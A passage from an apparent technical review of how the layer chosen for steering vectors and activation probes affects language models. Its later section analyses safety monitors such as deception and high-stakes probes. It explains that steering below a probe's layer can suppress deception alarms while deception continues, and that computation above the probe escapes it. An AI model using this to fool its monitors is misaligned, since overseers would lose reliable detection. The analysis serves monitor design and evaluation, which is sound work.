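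This agreement is partly expected, because calculus guarantees the full formula for a tiny push at the last token, and the other tokens cannot interfere because the last one does not affect them. The test shows that 32 directions and an average over other prompts are enough. They worked less well in the smaller GPT-2 models, where the average correlations were 0.77 and 0.81. The test also measured an internal score, the final state's component along the concept's own direction, rather than the text the model produced.

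A further result shows how uneven the gains are. To reach a given effect with the smallest total of squared lengths, one should push each layer in proportion to its gain. Nettasinghe and Joseph found that equal pushes at all layers typically needed two to five times that total. If the effects add up as the formula implies, this ratio equals

`1 + (standard deviation of the gains / mean gain)²`

so the gains at different layers had a standard deviation of one to two times their mean. Pushing only the last layer often needed about ten times the minimum, but this does not mean that the last layer responds weakly. In a 36-layer model, a single layer with a typical (root-mean-square) gain would need 36 times the minimum.

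The formula also works in newer models, even when the push is strong enough to change the word the model ranks first. The directions come from the Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one over many prompts and tokens, then multiplies it by the output matrix (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, 2026). Each row of the result is a direction for one word, equal to the average `r_l` for that word's logit in the notation above. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added such directions for 300 words about halfway up 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction made that word rank first among 1,500 candidates in 92% to 100% of cases. In the other, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 52% at that depth and 98.7% at 73% of the way up. The formula also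 predicted how the other words would shift, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the words were shuffled.

Other experiments isolate the effect of direction. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering along a probe's direction did not change the model's behaviour at any strength, but copying activations from one sentence to another did, at particular layers. A layer can therefore have high gain, but not along the probe's direction. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) similarly concludes that such failures are evidence against the assumption that a direction good for reading is also good for writing, not against steering in general.

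*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) repaired probes on this principle. For each layer, the researchers found the directions with the greatest effect on later activations and restricted the probe to them. Across 50 concepts, this raised the steering score by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, and hardly reduced the probe's accuracy. The gains were largest at early and middle layers, and the repaired probes often steered about as well as difference-of-means vectors. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), however, found a case where better directions helped less. It steered a language model at the tokens of an image, with equal relative doses at every layer. Jacobian directions tailored to each image strengthened steering where it already worked but did not make it work where it had failed.

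### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula is only the first term of a series. The next is

`½ · α² · v · H · v`

where the matrix H describes how the slope itself changes, or the curvature. Doubling the dose doubles the first term and quadruples this one. The sharp directions that Azizi and colleagues remove from steering vectors are those where the curvature is large, so taking them out also makes the simple formula more accurate.

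For very large doses there is an exact result. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, start from the fact that each block rescales its input, so its output stays within bounds however large α becomes. The added vector eventually swamps everything else in the stream, and after the final rescaling only its direction is left:

`logits → W_U · norm(v)`

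If a vector is added at every token, an extreme dose makes the model stop responding to the prompt, whatever the prompt or layer. A depth curve measured at such doses therefore shows only how the vectors differ between layers. As the dose rises toward this extreme, most words related to the concept first become more likely and then less likely, which no formula with a fixed slope can reproduce. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall in language models of many sizes.

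In a simplified model without layers, the harm to ordinary text prediction provably starts out proportional to the square of the dose, α, while the intended effect starts out proportional to α itself. Halving a small dose therefore halves the intended effect but removes three quarters of the harm. In eleven real models, the harm had the same U-shape around zero and levelled off at large doses, as the limit implies.

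A second weakness is that J depends on the prompt. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small network with four inputs, two of which respond best to steering at layer 1 and two at layer 2. Steering an input at the wrong layer moves it away from the intended behaviour. This could not happen in a purely linear network, because every input would have the same J. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B and found steering less reliable where the differences between paired examples pointed in varying directions. Averaging these differences then produces a vector that suits few of the individual prompts.

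The formula also implies that the effects of pushes at two layers add up. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of layers in Qwen2.5-Omni. For joy, eight pairs had a larger effect than the sum of the two layers' separate effects. For sadness, six pairs had a smaller effect than the best single layer. The larger effects for joy need not mean that the layers interact, because the classifier that scored the text outputs a probability. Suppose one push raises the probability of joy from 0.02 to 0.05. Two such pushes, if their effects add up in logits, raise it to 0.12. That is an increase of 0.10, although the separate increases sum to only 0.06. The pairs that did worse than a single layer are harder to explain this way.

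### A toy model with six blocks

The following invented model illustrates how one mechanism can produce several different depth curves. Its state at the final token is two numbers, a and b, both initially 0. Block 1 does nothing. Block 2 overwrites a with x, a value it reads from another token in the prompt. Blocks 3 to 6 each add 0.25a to b, and the output is b. With x = 3, a is 3 from block 2 onwards, b rises by 0.75 at each later block, and the output is 3.

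| After block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe on a can read x | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Change in output from adding 1 to a | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Change in output from adding 1 to b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after copying in (a, b) from a run with x = 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Addition to a that raises the output by 1 | none | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | none |

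After block 1, the sensitivity vector `r_l` is (0, 1), because block 2 removes any change to `a`. After block 2 and each later block, it is (0.25 × the number of blocks left, 1).

Each row has a counterpart in the experiments. The probe on *a* stays perfect to the end, while the effect of changing *a* falls to zero. Similarly, Wang and colleagues could read emotions best at the last layer of Qwen but could not steer joy there. The failure after block 1 resembles a result from Zhou and colleagues, whose edit to the error signal in Llama-2-13B had no effect at layer 10 but worked from layer 15.

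The row for b corresponds to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained separately at each layer. The curve for these vectors is fairly flat because an optimiser can search for a direction that the later layers preserve or use.

Copying the whole state fails only after block 1, when x has not yet arrived from the other token. This matches the failed patches by Shih and colleagues at layers 7 and 8, which come before the layers that bring in the task. In a real model, information arrives over several layers, so the effect of a copy grows gradually with depth. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compared two phrasings of the same question and removed the difference between their states at one layer. In Qwen1.5-4B, the gap in the answer's log-probability was 2.49 without this change, and 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 with it at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. The remaining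 gap must have entered by a route that this change did not equalise, most likely attention to other tokens.

The last row corresponds to weight editing. If the size of the edit is unrestricted, an edit after any block from 2 to 5 can reach the target. A score based only on success would be perfect for all four blocks and would hide the fourfold difference in edit size. Hase and colleagues found nearly that pattern. ROME edits succeeded at every layer they tried except the last, whether or not tracing had singled out that layer.

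The toy model is linear and has no rescaling or self-repair, so it cannot reproduce the breakdown of text at high doses or the way layers make up for a missing one.

### Output alignment

Billa's explanation for the success of late steering starts from the model's readout, C, which is the final rescaling followed by the output matrix. If the readout is roughly linear, then

`C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)`

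and adding the vector d raises the words that the logit lens would read from d itself. From this Billa predicts that difference-of-means steering works at layers where the logit lens can already read the answer. Where a probe finds the answer but the logit lens does not, such steering should fail, and only more complex methods, such as amplifying the features of a sparse autoencoder, might succeed.

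This account sets J to the identity in the first-order formula, as if the later layers did nothing. That is correct at the last layer and, by the result of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, at any layer once the dose is extreme. At earlier layers with less extreme doses, the premise has to be tested, and it does fairly well for Billa's one-word answers. The score that `C(d)` gives the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect in three models. One exception also supports the premise. For odd and even numbers, the logit lens reached 27% accuracy in Gemma-2-2B, but steering had almost no effect. The readout of the steering vector ranked "odd" only about 13,000th in the vocabulary, so the vector was not aligned with the word.

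However, the premise is flawed because the rescaling inside C removes the length of its input, so `C(d)` is the same for vectors of length 2.4 and 112.5 that point in the same direction. `C(d)` can show which words a vector promotes, but not how strongly the vector will promote them once it is added to the stream.

The clearest evidence against output alignment comes from function vectors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested them on 12 tasks in six models, building each vector with one wording of the task and applying it to prompts with another, for 4,032 pairs in all. Steering accuracy matched or exceeded logit-lens accuracy for every task in every model, by up to 91 percentage points. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the logit lens could read the answers only from about layers 28 to 32. Steering often succeeded where the lens could read nothing, although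 Nadaf had expected the lens to fail wherever steering failed. The lens could read the answer where steering failed in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model.

Two further results support the same conclusion. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used small models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as baking cakes, and steered with the difference that fine-tuning had made to the activations. Words read from this difference became more relevant with depth, up to the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle layers and worse after them. The Jacobian directions promoted single words from halfway up the model, so a fixed vector can evidently work at layers where little can be read with the output matrix.

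Billa anticipates some of these objections by limiting the account to single-token answers. This limit answers the objection from the fine-tuned models but not the one from Nadaf's function vectors, because those tasks also have answers that the logit lens can score. The findings still fit a narrower account, in which a vector built by averaging to represent one fixed word tends to work at layers where the word has already taken its output form.

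### Readability times remaining depth

Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs two things, a concept that the layer already represents clearly and enough later layers to act on the change:

`steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at l − θ) × max(0, L_max − l − τ)`

`L_max` is the index of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. The formula is zero at the last layer and peaks between the rise of the probe curve and the output. In the toy model, it is exactly right for changes to a, which is readable from block 2 and has an effect proportional to the number of blocks left. It is wrong for changes to b, which work just as well at the end of the model. The number of remaining layers approximates gain only if those layers contribute about equally.

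| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The two matches are weak support. Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each model to match its steering peak, so they fitted two constants to a single number. In Qwen, the threshold of 0.54 lies just below the best probe accuracy, about 0.56. The predicted curve therefore depends on differences of two percentage points, measured on 125 texts, where the standard error of one accuracy is about four points. In Phi-4, a τ of 14 implies that steering has no effect from layer 17 onwards. Wang and colleagues successfully steered this model towards joy using layers 12, 16, 20 and 24 together, so the result doesn't show whether layers 20 and 24 contributed.

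In MiniCPM, the formula misses the measured peak by nine layers even with free thresholds. Wang and colleagues reply that there must be a third factor, a depth below which a given model does not respond however readable the concept is. They leave measuring it to future work. A third constant per model would make the formula fit almost any single peak. However, steering barely worked in MiniCPM, so its measured peak may be noise, in which case the miss is as weak a test of the formula as the hits are.

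Stronger objections come from other experiments. Emneby and colleagues kept the layer fixed, and with it the number of remaining layers, and found that copying activations along the direction that best predicted the year of birth had no effect. Billa's intervention worked best at layer 24 for several kinds of answer, with only one layer left. Wang and colleagues argue that intervening at a late layer fails because the model has already selected a word, but a vector in the right format changes that word easily even at a late layer. The earlier selection therefore limits which directions work near the output but does not prevent steering there.

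### Stages of processing

The four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed give a broader but less exact explanation. If early layers assemble words, middle layers work out properties of the text, and late layers choose and sharpen the next word, then steering should work best in the middle layers for behaviours and near the end for single words. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this reasoning. Its measure of which training examples matter for a concept gave the highest scores in the middle layers, and the paper suggests steering most strongly there to avoid disrupting how the model reads the input or writes the output.

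Results from the Jacobian lens are consistent with the same account. According to *U-Space* (2026), the lens works best after the first third of the model and before the final layers, which mostly represent the next word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the layers from 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Most of the best layers in Raj's sweep fall in this range, but this is weak evidence because 54% of layers picked at random would too.

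Nadaf's best layers, 2 to 8, are earlier than this account predicts, and so is layer 0 of Qwen2.5-Math, where Sinii and colleagues trained a vector that achieved most of the possible gain. It is plausible that a vector added early takes effect in the middle layers, since it still passes through them, but then the account no longer predicts where to add the vector. The dip that Sinii and colleagues traced to one normalisation step is also unrelated to stages. The stages are more useful for explaining why J and the available directions change with depth than for choosing a layer.

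### Different methods, different questions

Hase and colleagues explain the mismatch between tracing and editing by saying that the two methods measure different things. Tracing identifies which states carry a fact in the normal run, and editing tests where a new weight can override it. A successful edit at some layer doesn't show whether success grows with the strength of the tracing effect, whether the model could have been changed without touching that layer, or whether a different layer would have been better.

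*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same reasoning to steering. A vector that reliably produces refusals can be used to control refusal. To claim that the model has an internal refusal variable, one would also have to show, for example, that the vector works on other kinds of text and combines properly with the rest of the computation. The register edit by Shih and colleagues passed a test of the second property, but few steering vectors have been tested for it.

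Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that even two interventions on the same component can measure unrelated quantities. Patching changes the output by the difference between the component's values in the two runs. Removing the component changes it by its value in the current run alone. In a constructed example, the answer flips when a score rises above 0, and in the current run the score is −1. Each of two components contributes −0.5 in this run and +1 in the other:

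- Copying one component from the other run adds 1.5, which brings the score to 0.5 and flips the answer.
- Removing one component adds 0.5, which brings the score to −0.5 and leaves the answer as it was.

So both components would look decisive under patching and neither would under removal, even without any self-repair by later layers. A component that looks important under patching but dispensable under removal therefore need not have a backup, and this pattern does not by itself establish self-repair.

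It is too pessimistic to hold strictly that the best layers for different methods have no reason to agree, even with equal doses and matching tokens. Hundia and colleagues used the separation measure d', computed without any steering, to find layers that gave most of the possible effect, and the gradient scores of Datta and colleagues found better layers for editing than tracing did. Both measures share something with the intervention they predict, since d' uses the steering vector's own direction and the gradients include the response of the output. This helps because, in the first-order formula, methods agree to the extent that they depend on the same factors. The view of Hase and colleagues is compatible with that, but on its own it does not determine how far any two methods should agree or which layer to choose.

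### Late peaks for words, middle peaks for behaviours

In the sweeps for behaviours such as refusal, the effect peaks near the middle layers, while in Billa's sweeps for single words it peaks near the output. Answer length cannot fully explain this difference, because Raj scored behaviours by comparing the logits of two answer options, so the outcome there was also the choice of one token.

A small addition to the toy model produces both patterns. Suppose the prompt is a question with options A and B, and either letter may stand for the behaviour. Let s be +1 if A stands for it and −1 if B does. Let x be +1 if the model leans towards the behaviour and −1 if it leans away. All four combinations of s and x are equally common. Block 2 again writes x into a, but blocks 3 to 6 now each add 0.25 · s · a to b. A positive output means the model answers A.

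Now compute two difference-of-means vectors after each block. The behaviour vector compares runs with x = +1 and x = −1. Its a-part is 2 everywhere, and its b-part is 0, because the two letters cancel. The word vector compares runs that end in "A" with runs that end in "B". Its a-part cancels, and its b-part grows from 0 after block 2 to 2 after block 6. Adding each vector at its natural length gives:

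| After block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour vector: rise in the preference for the behaviour | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Word vector: rise in the preference for "A" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The same model and recipe produce opposite curves for the two vectors. The behaviour vector works only while blocks remain that can combine it with the order of the options. A vector added after the last block makes "A" more likely in every prompt, but "A" is the option that shows the behaviour in only half of them, so the vector reduces the behaviour in the other half. The word vector doesn't need later blocks, but averaging can't find it until the layers where the model has begun to write the word.

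If real models work like this, the late peak for words should disappear when the direction is not computed by averaging. The Jacobian directions support this prediction, since they promote single words from about halfway through the layers. Vectors for something that later layers must combine with the prompt should work in early layers even when the answer is one word, and function vectors do. For example, a vector for "translate into Spanish" does not determine the output word, which also depends on the input.

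The explanation does not fit all the findings. In the toy model, the behaviour vector works best as soon as the value exists. In real sweeps, the effect builds up over several layers before it peaks, perhaps because different prompts and components supply the value at different depths. The explanation also does not show why function vectors work best at layers 2 to 8 and Raj's behaviour vectors around layer 13. Unequal intervention strength could account for part of that difference. If a function vector has the same length at every layer, it is larger relative to the activations at the early layers, where they are small.

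## Monitors and control tools fixed at one layer

Most monitors that read a model's activations use a probe at one fixed layer, and many steering tools add a vector at one layer or a short block of layers. Developers have to pick the layer before they know which prompts the model will receive. The best layer for reading a property often differs from the best one for changing it, and both can depend on the model, the behaviour and the wording of the prompts.

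### How developers choose a monitor's layer

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes in the paper take as input the model's activations on the user's prompt, from one fixed layer in the middle of the model. This adds very little computation, because the model produces these activations anyway.

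The paper varied how a probe combines the scores of individual tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, which can run to about a million tokens. Dilution is a likely cause, since the average is only about 0.0001 if 100 tokens score 1 and 900,000 score 0. The paper's preferred probe, which is also nonlinear, takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It missed 9% of the attacks in short prompts and 3% of those in very long ones. Both probes read the same layer, so when a monitor fails on new data, the layer is not necessarily the cause.

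Kramár and colleagues also send the prompts on which the probe is unsure to a language model classifier. Sending 8% of the prompts gave a lower error than using the probe or the classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. None of their probes reliably stops people who deliberately try to evade it.

Two sets of probes from 2025 read lower layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, of the safety lab Apollo Research, looked for deception at layer 22, a relative depth of 0.28. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) read layer 31, a depth of 0.39, to find conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. Both layer numbers come from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), which also reports that the high-stakes team picked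 the layer where a simple probe was most accurate in cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest).

Anthropic wants such monitors because reading a model's text may catch less as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate activations into text, but the company does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

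### Reading and steering layers in one pipeline

Bajwa and Poesio chose a layer for detection and a block of layers for steering separately, for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

1. For detection, they trained a difference-of-means probe at every layer. They took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
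2. For steering, they added each layer's vector at that layer alone, scaled to move the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. They took the five neighbouring layers whose effects had the largest sum.

To measure the effect of steering, they showed the model a dialogue without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. If D is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", then

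`effect = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)`

An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model judged the steered dialogue the same way it judges dialogues that do have the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering block | Best AUROC, held-out data of the same kind | Best AUROC, new kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
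| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

The steering block ends ten layers before the detection layer for high stakes and nine layers before it for sycophancy. For deception, the detection layer falls inside the block, but only because of how Bajwa and Poesio chose among layers with nearly equal scores. The AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so a probe at layer 18, after the block, would have classified the training data almost as well.

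They suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. Their deceptive and honest examples differ only in whether the instructions describe the assistant as deceptive or honest. A probe for sycophancy has to combine the reply with whether the user's claim is true, and the stakes depend on the whole situation. The order of the layers fits this idea, but with only three behaviours and three quite different datasets, it could have other causes.

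The steering blocks were probably early partly because of how the test was designed. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the dialogue tokens, while the model gave its verdict at the end of the prompt. As with a patch at the landmark's name, the change could reach the answer only through attention in later layers, which favours steering early. Raj swept the layers of a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, measuring a choice between two answers, and found layer 16 best for sycophancy.

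Steering the blocks is also an unreliable way to change what the model writes. When Bajwa and Poesio steered whole blocks and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the replies from 1 to 10, the high-stakes vector raised the average score from 4.1 to 7.5 on prompts like the training data. On conversations unlike the training data, the same vector at the same strength had an effect of 1.34 on the model's verdict but raised the judge's average score only from 1.7 to 2.4. For deception, the judge's scores barely changed.

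For sycophancy, steering the five layers one at a time had given the largest total effect of any block, but steering all five together at the same strength gave an effect of −0.53, which moved the verdict in the wrong direction. The judge scored the replies 9.7 for sycophancy, up from about 1, and only 2.9 out of 10 for coherence. One possible reason is that the combined steering was too strong, since each vector alone is long enough to cover the whole gap between the two averages, and the higher layers in the block add theirs to a stream that the lower ones have already shifted.

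### Choosing the layer by detection on new data

A monitor must recognise the behaviour in data unlike its training examples. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless examples, Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe caught 94% of the high-stakes examples in held-out data of the same kind as its training data, but only 7% in real conversations. Their best deception probe caught 8% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 can therefore be nearly useless at a realistic rate of false alarms.

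Bajwa and Poesio selected each layer on training data, which keeps the test data out of the choice but can favour a layer where the probe overfits. They attribute most of their lower scores, compared with the earlier probes, to the smaller model. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the gap for the high-stakes probes, because the 2025 probes averaged an AUROC of 0.887 in an 8B model and 0.916 in the 70B model, a difference of 0.03. On the real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's attention-based probe scored 0.755, against about 0.96 for the corresponding 70B probe. The probes also differed in layer, number of training examples and which tokens they read, and nobody has tested how much each difference contributes.

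*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tests probes for harmful instructions in models that control robots, gives an extreme example of a badly chosen layer. When the search for a probe layer could pick any layer, it picked layers near the input in both models, where the AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00. In one model, it picked layer 0 in four of five splits of the data. A probe at layer 0, before any layer has combined information from different tokens, can learn which words tend to occur in harmful instructions, but not what an instruction means in context. The researchers therefore excluded the first quarter of the layers, a rule they fixed before seeing any results obtained with it.

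A better procedure would be to train the probes on one kind of data, choose the layer using a second kind, and estimate how well the finished monitor works using a third. If probes at several layers do about equally well on the second kind, the choice among those layers matters little.

A steering test cannot replace this, because in the six-block toy model it would have rejected a perfect probe after the last block. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar mismatch between reading and steering at the layers they chose. Their logistic-regression probe, averaged over tokens, was the best of their probes at detecting role-played deception and high-stakes conversations, but steering with logistic-regression directions worked worst. On dialogues like the deception training data, steering at twice the normal strength had an effect of 0.13 with logistic-regression directions, compared with 1.53 with difference-of-means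 vectors.

A failed steering test can still be a useful warning, because if the model does not use the direction, the probe may be detecting something that was only correlated with the behaviour in the training data. However, Emneby and colleagues found two directions that had no effect when used for steering, one of which did badly on new examples while the other did well. Testing a monitor on new data, rather than steering, shows whether it detects the behaviour.

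### Computation above the probe

A probe at layer 12 receives nothing that layers 13 to 32 compute at the same token. At later tokens, the state after layer 12 still depends only on the text so far and on what the first 12 layers compute from it, so higher layers can influence it only through the words they select, which become part of that text. If the model works out at layer 25 that a request is dangerous, but nothing in the text reflects this, the probe cannot detect that conclusion, however long the answer gets.

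This makes the reasoning that concerns Lindsey harder to catch with a probe at an early layer. Biran and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B two-step questions, and as far as their method can show, a probe at layer 22 would usually have been too early to catch even the intermediate answer. The deception probe in the later model of the same size is at that layer.

It makes more sense to place a probe after the step of the computation it has to detect than to move it to the last layer by default, because the final layers increasingly represent the next word and may remove other information. A middle or even early layer may be enough for a request whose wording already reveals its purpose. A prompt monitor such as Kramár and colleagues' reads only the user's input, so whatever its layer, it runs too early to detect a decision that the model reaches while writing.

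### Steering before the probe

If a steering tool acts at a lower layer than the probe, the probe reads the altered state. Let w be the weights of a linear probe at layer m and v a vector added with strength α at a lower layer l. In the first-order approximation, the probe's score changes by

`change in score ≈ α · w · J_(l→m) · v`

where J is again the product of the Jacobians of the layers in between. If both operate at the same layer and the probe reads the stream after the addition, the change is exactly α · w · v.

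A difference-of-means probe might score honest examples 0 on average and deceptive ones 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio scale their vectors so that a strength of 1 covers the gap between the two averages. Subtracting the vector at that strength just before the probe therefore lowers the average score of deceptive text to 0 and stops most of the alarms. The scores would fall by the same amount even if the model kept deceiving. This is a realistic possibility, because the judge found hardly any change in deception when Bajwa and Poesio steered layers 11 to 15, which include the detection layer.

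The distortion is harder to predict when several layers separate steering from detection. For high stakes, there are ten layers between the end of the steering block and the detection layer. These layers may weaken the injected vector, as Hahami and colleagues found in this model, or turn it into other directions that the probe responds to. Developers would have to run the probe on steered text to measure the combined effect, then set the threshold again.

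A probe at an earlier layer than the steering tool avoids the problem at the current token, but it can't directly measure whether the steering worked, since the change happens after the probe's layer. Its readings can still change over a longer answer, because steering changes the words the model generates, and those words become part of its input.

Another option is to pass the finished text through the model again without steering and run the probe on that pass. This takes extra computation, but the probe's threshold stays valid because the activations are unsteered. However, the second pass only shows how the unsteered model processes the text. Finding out what the steered model was computing when it produced the text requires running the probe on the steered run.

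### Moving a layer choice to other models and prompts

The high-stakes probes directly test whether relative depth carries over between models. Bajwa and Poesio used training data from the 2025 study but selected layer 20 of 32, a relative depth of 0.63, compared with 0.39 in the earlier study's larger model. Copying the larger model's relative depth would have put their probe at about layer 12. Some of the gap may come from the selection method, since one team used the AUROC of difference-of-means probes and the other used the accuracy of logistic regression.

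The selected layer can change with the data split, even within one model. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, the search over the remaining layers picked layers 22, 15, 11, 24 and 21 for one robot model in five splits of the same data. For Llama-2, which has the same number of layers, it picked layer 14 every time. The variation may matter little if the probe is about equally accurate at all five layers, but then it also means little that one of them was "best".

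The layer chosen for steering can change when prompts are worded differently. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, searched for changes to yes-or-no questions about personality that made steering fail but kept the meaning roughly the same. They swapped in synonyms, changed characters or replaced words with ones that a language model suggested. They then computed new steering vectors from altered training questions and chose the layer again with LayerNavigator, the score that adds separation and consistency.

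The paper's summary reports shifts of up to 17 layers, although its detailed results include average shifts of 20. The largest shifts are for vectors made with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. For difference-of-means vectors, the average shifts in the main results are between 0.7 and 6.7 layers.

These figures describe the layer that the score selects, which is not always the layer where steering works best. Le and Le also tried every layer to find the best one, and measured its distance from the selected layer. On unaltered questions, the two were at most three layers apart in 27 of the 36 combinations of model, method and trait in their main results. With altered questions, the distance grew in 29 of the 36.

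Together, the two measurements show that the best layer also moved. The table gives the averages for difference-of-means vectors in Qwen3-14B. If the selected layer moves by 3 and its distance from the best layer grows from 1 to 15, the best layer must have moved by at least 15 − 3 − 1 = 11 layers.

| Trait | Shift of the selected layer | Distance from the best layer, original questions | Distance, altered questions | Smallest possible shift of the best layer |
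|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a religion | 0.7 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Self-improvement | 5.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

The practical loss may be smaller than these distances suggest. Le and Le selected alterations that make steering fail, so the effect may be weak at every layer, and when it is nearly equal across layers, the best layer can shift far by chance. Ordinary typos and rephrasings should also do less damage than the worst ones a search can find. It would be more useful for developers to measure how much of the effect remains at the original layer on prompts that users write themselves.

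In the larger models, difference-of-means vectors computed from altered questions steered the models better on altered questions and mostly kept their effect on the original ones. But the layer chosen by the layer score was often not the one where the new vectors worked best, so someone who relied on the score could miss much of the improvement.

### Steering several layers at once

Spreading the intervention over several layers makes it less dependent on any single choice. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* does this with a Gaussian schedule, a bell-shaped curve of strengths centred on one layer. In general form,

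`strength at layer l = α · e^(−(l − c)² / (2w²))`

where c is the central layer and w sets the width. With a width of 4, a layer four away from the centre gets 61% of the full strength, and a layer eight away gets 14%.

The method improved honesty in six of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, compared with no steering and with steering a single layer. The test separates honesty from knowledge, so a model does not lose points for being wrong about something it does not know. In two of the models, the researchers also compared schedules with the same total strength. The Gaussian schedule did better than spreading the strength evenly over all layers, over a band of layers or at random, so its advantage in those models does not come merely from greater total strength. The schedule still needs a centre and a width, so the choice of layer is less critical but still has to be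 made.

Steering all layers has given less consistent results. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derived vectors from adapters that they had trained to make a model use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language. The vector for a layer is the average rate at which the layer's activation changes as the adapter is turned up. The table shows how often the output had the intended style, averaged over the three styles and their combinations. It also gives the effective number of layers,

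`effective number = 1 / (sum of p_l² over all layers)`

where `p_l` is layer l's share of the total squared length of the vectors. Eight equally long vectors, with none elsewhere, give an effective number of 8.

| Model | One layer | All layers | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |

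The benefit also depends on the style. Gemma's small gain comes entirely from archaic language, which rose from 35% to 46% while the other two styles fell slightly. In Mistral, analogies fell from 17% to 0.3%. The effective number does not predict which models gain, since the model with the middle value is the one that lost. Kunda and colleagues also used adapters trained at all layers for the second column, so the number of steered layers is not the only difference between the two columns.

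Other methods let the strength or the set of layers vary while the model runs. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) steers every layer whose difference-of-means vector classifies its own training data with an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) At each token and layer, the method adds as much of the vector as it can while keeping the activation within the range typical of the target behaviour. If the vector cannot bring an activation into that range, the method moves it as close as the vector allows.

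In all six models, this method did better than contrastive vectors of fixed strength, averaged over seven datasets. Choosing layers by how well they classify has the same weakness seen with probes. Limiting the strength at each token probably makes a poor choice of layer less harmful, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the layer rule from the effect of varying the strength.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, start from all layers and remove some when the effect gets too strong. They don't add a vector. Instead, they enlarge the keys of the instruction's tokens, the vectors that determine how much attention later tokens pay to them. At each new word, their method compares the steered and unsteered predictions and accepts the steered one only if

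`p(steered top word) ≥ β · p(unsteered top word)`

where both probabilities come from the unsteered run and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the test fails, the method drops the half of the layers with the least influence and tries again, and if no set passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

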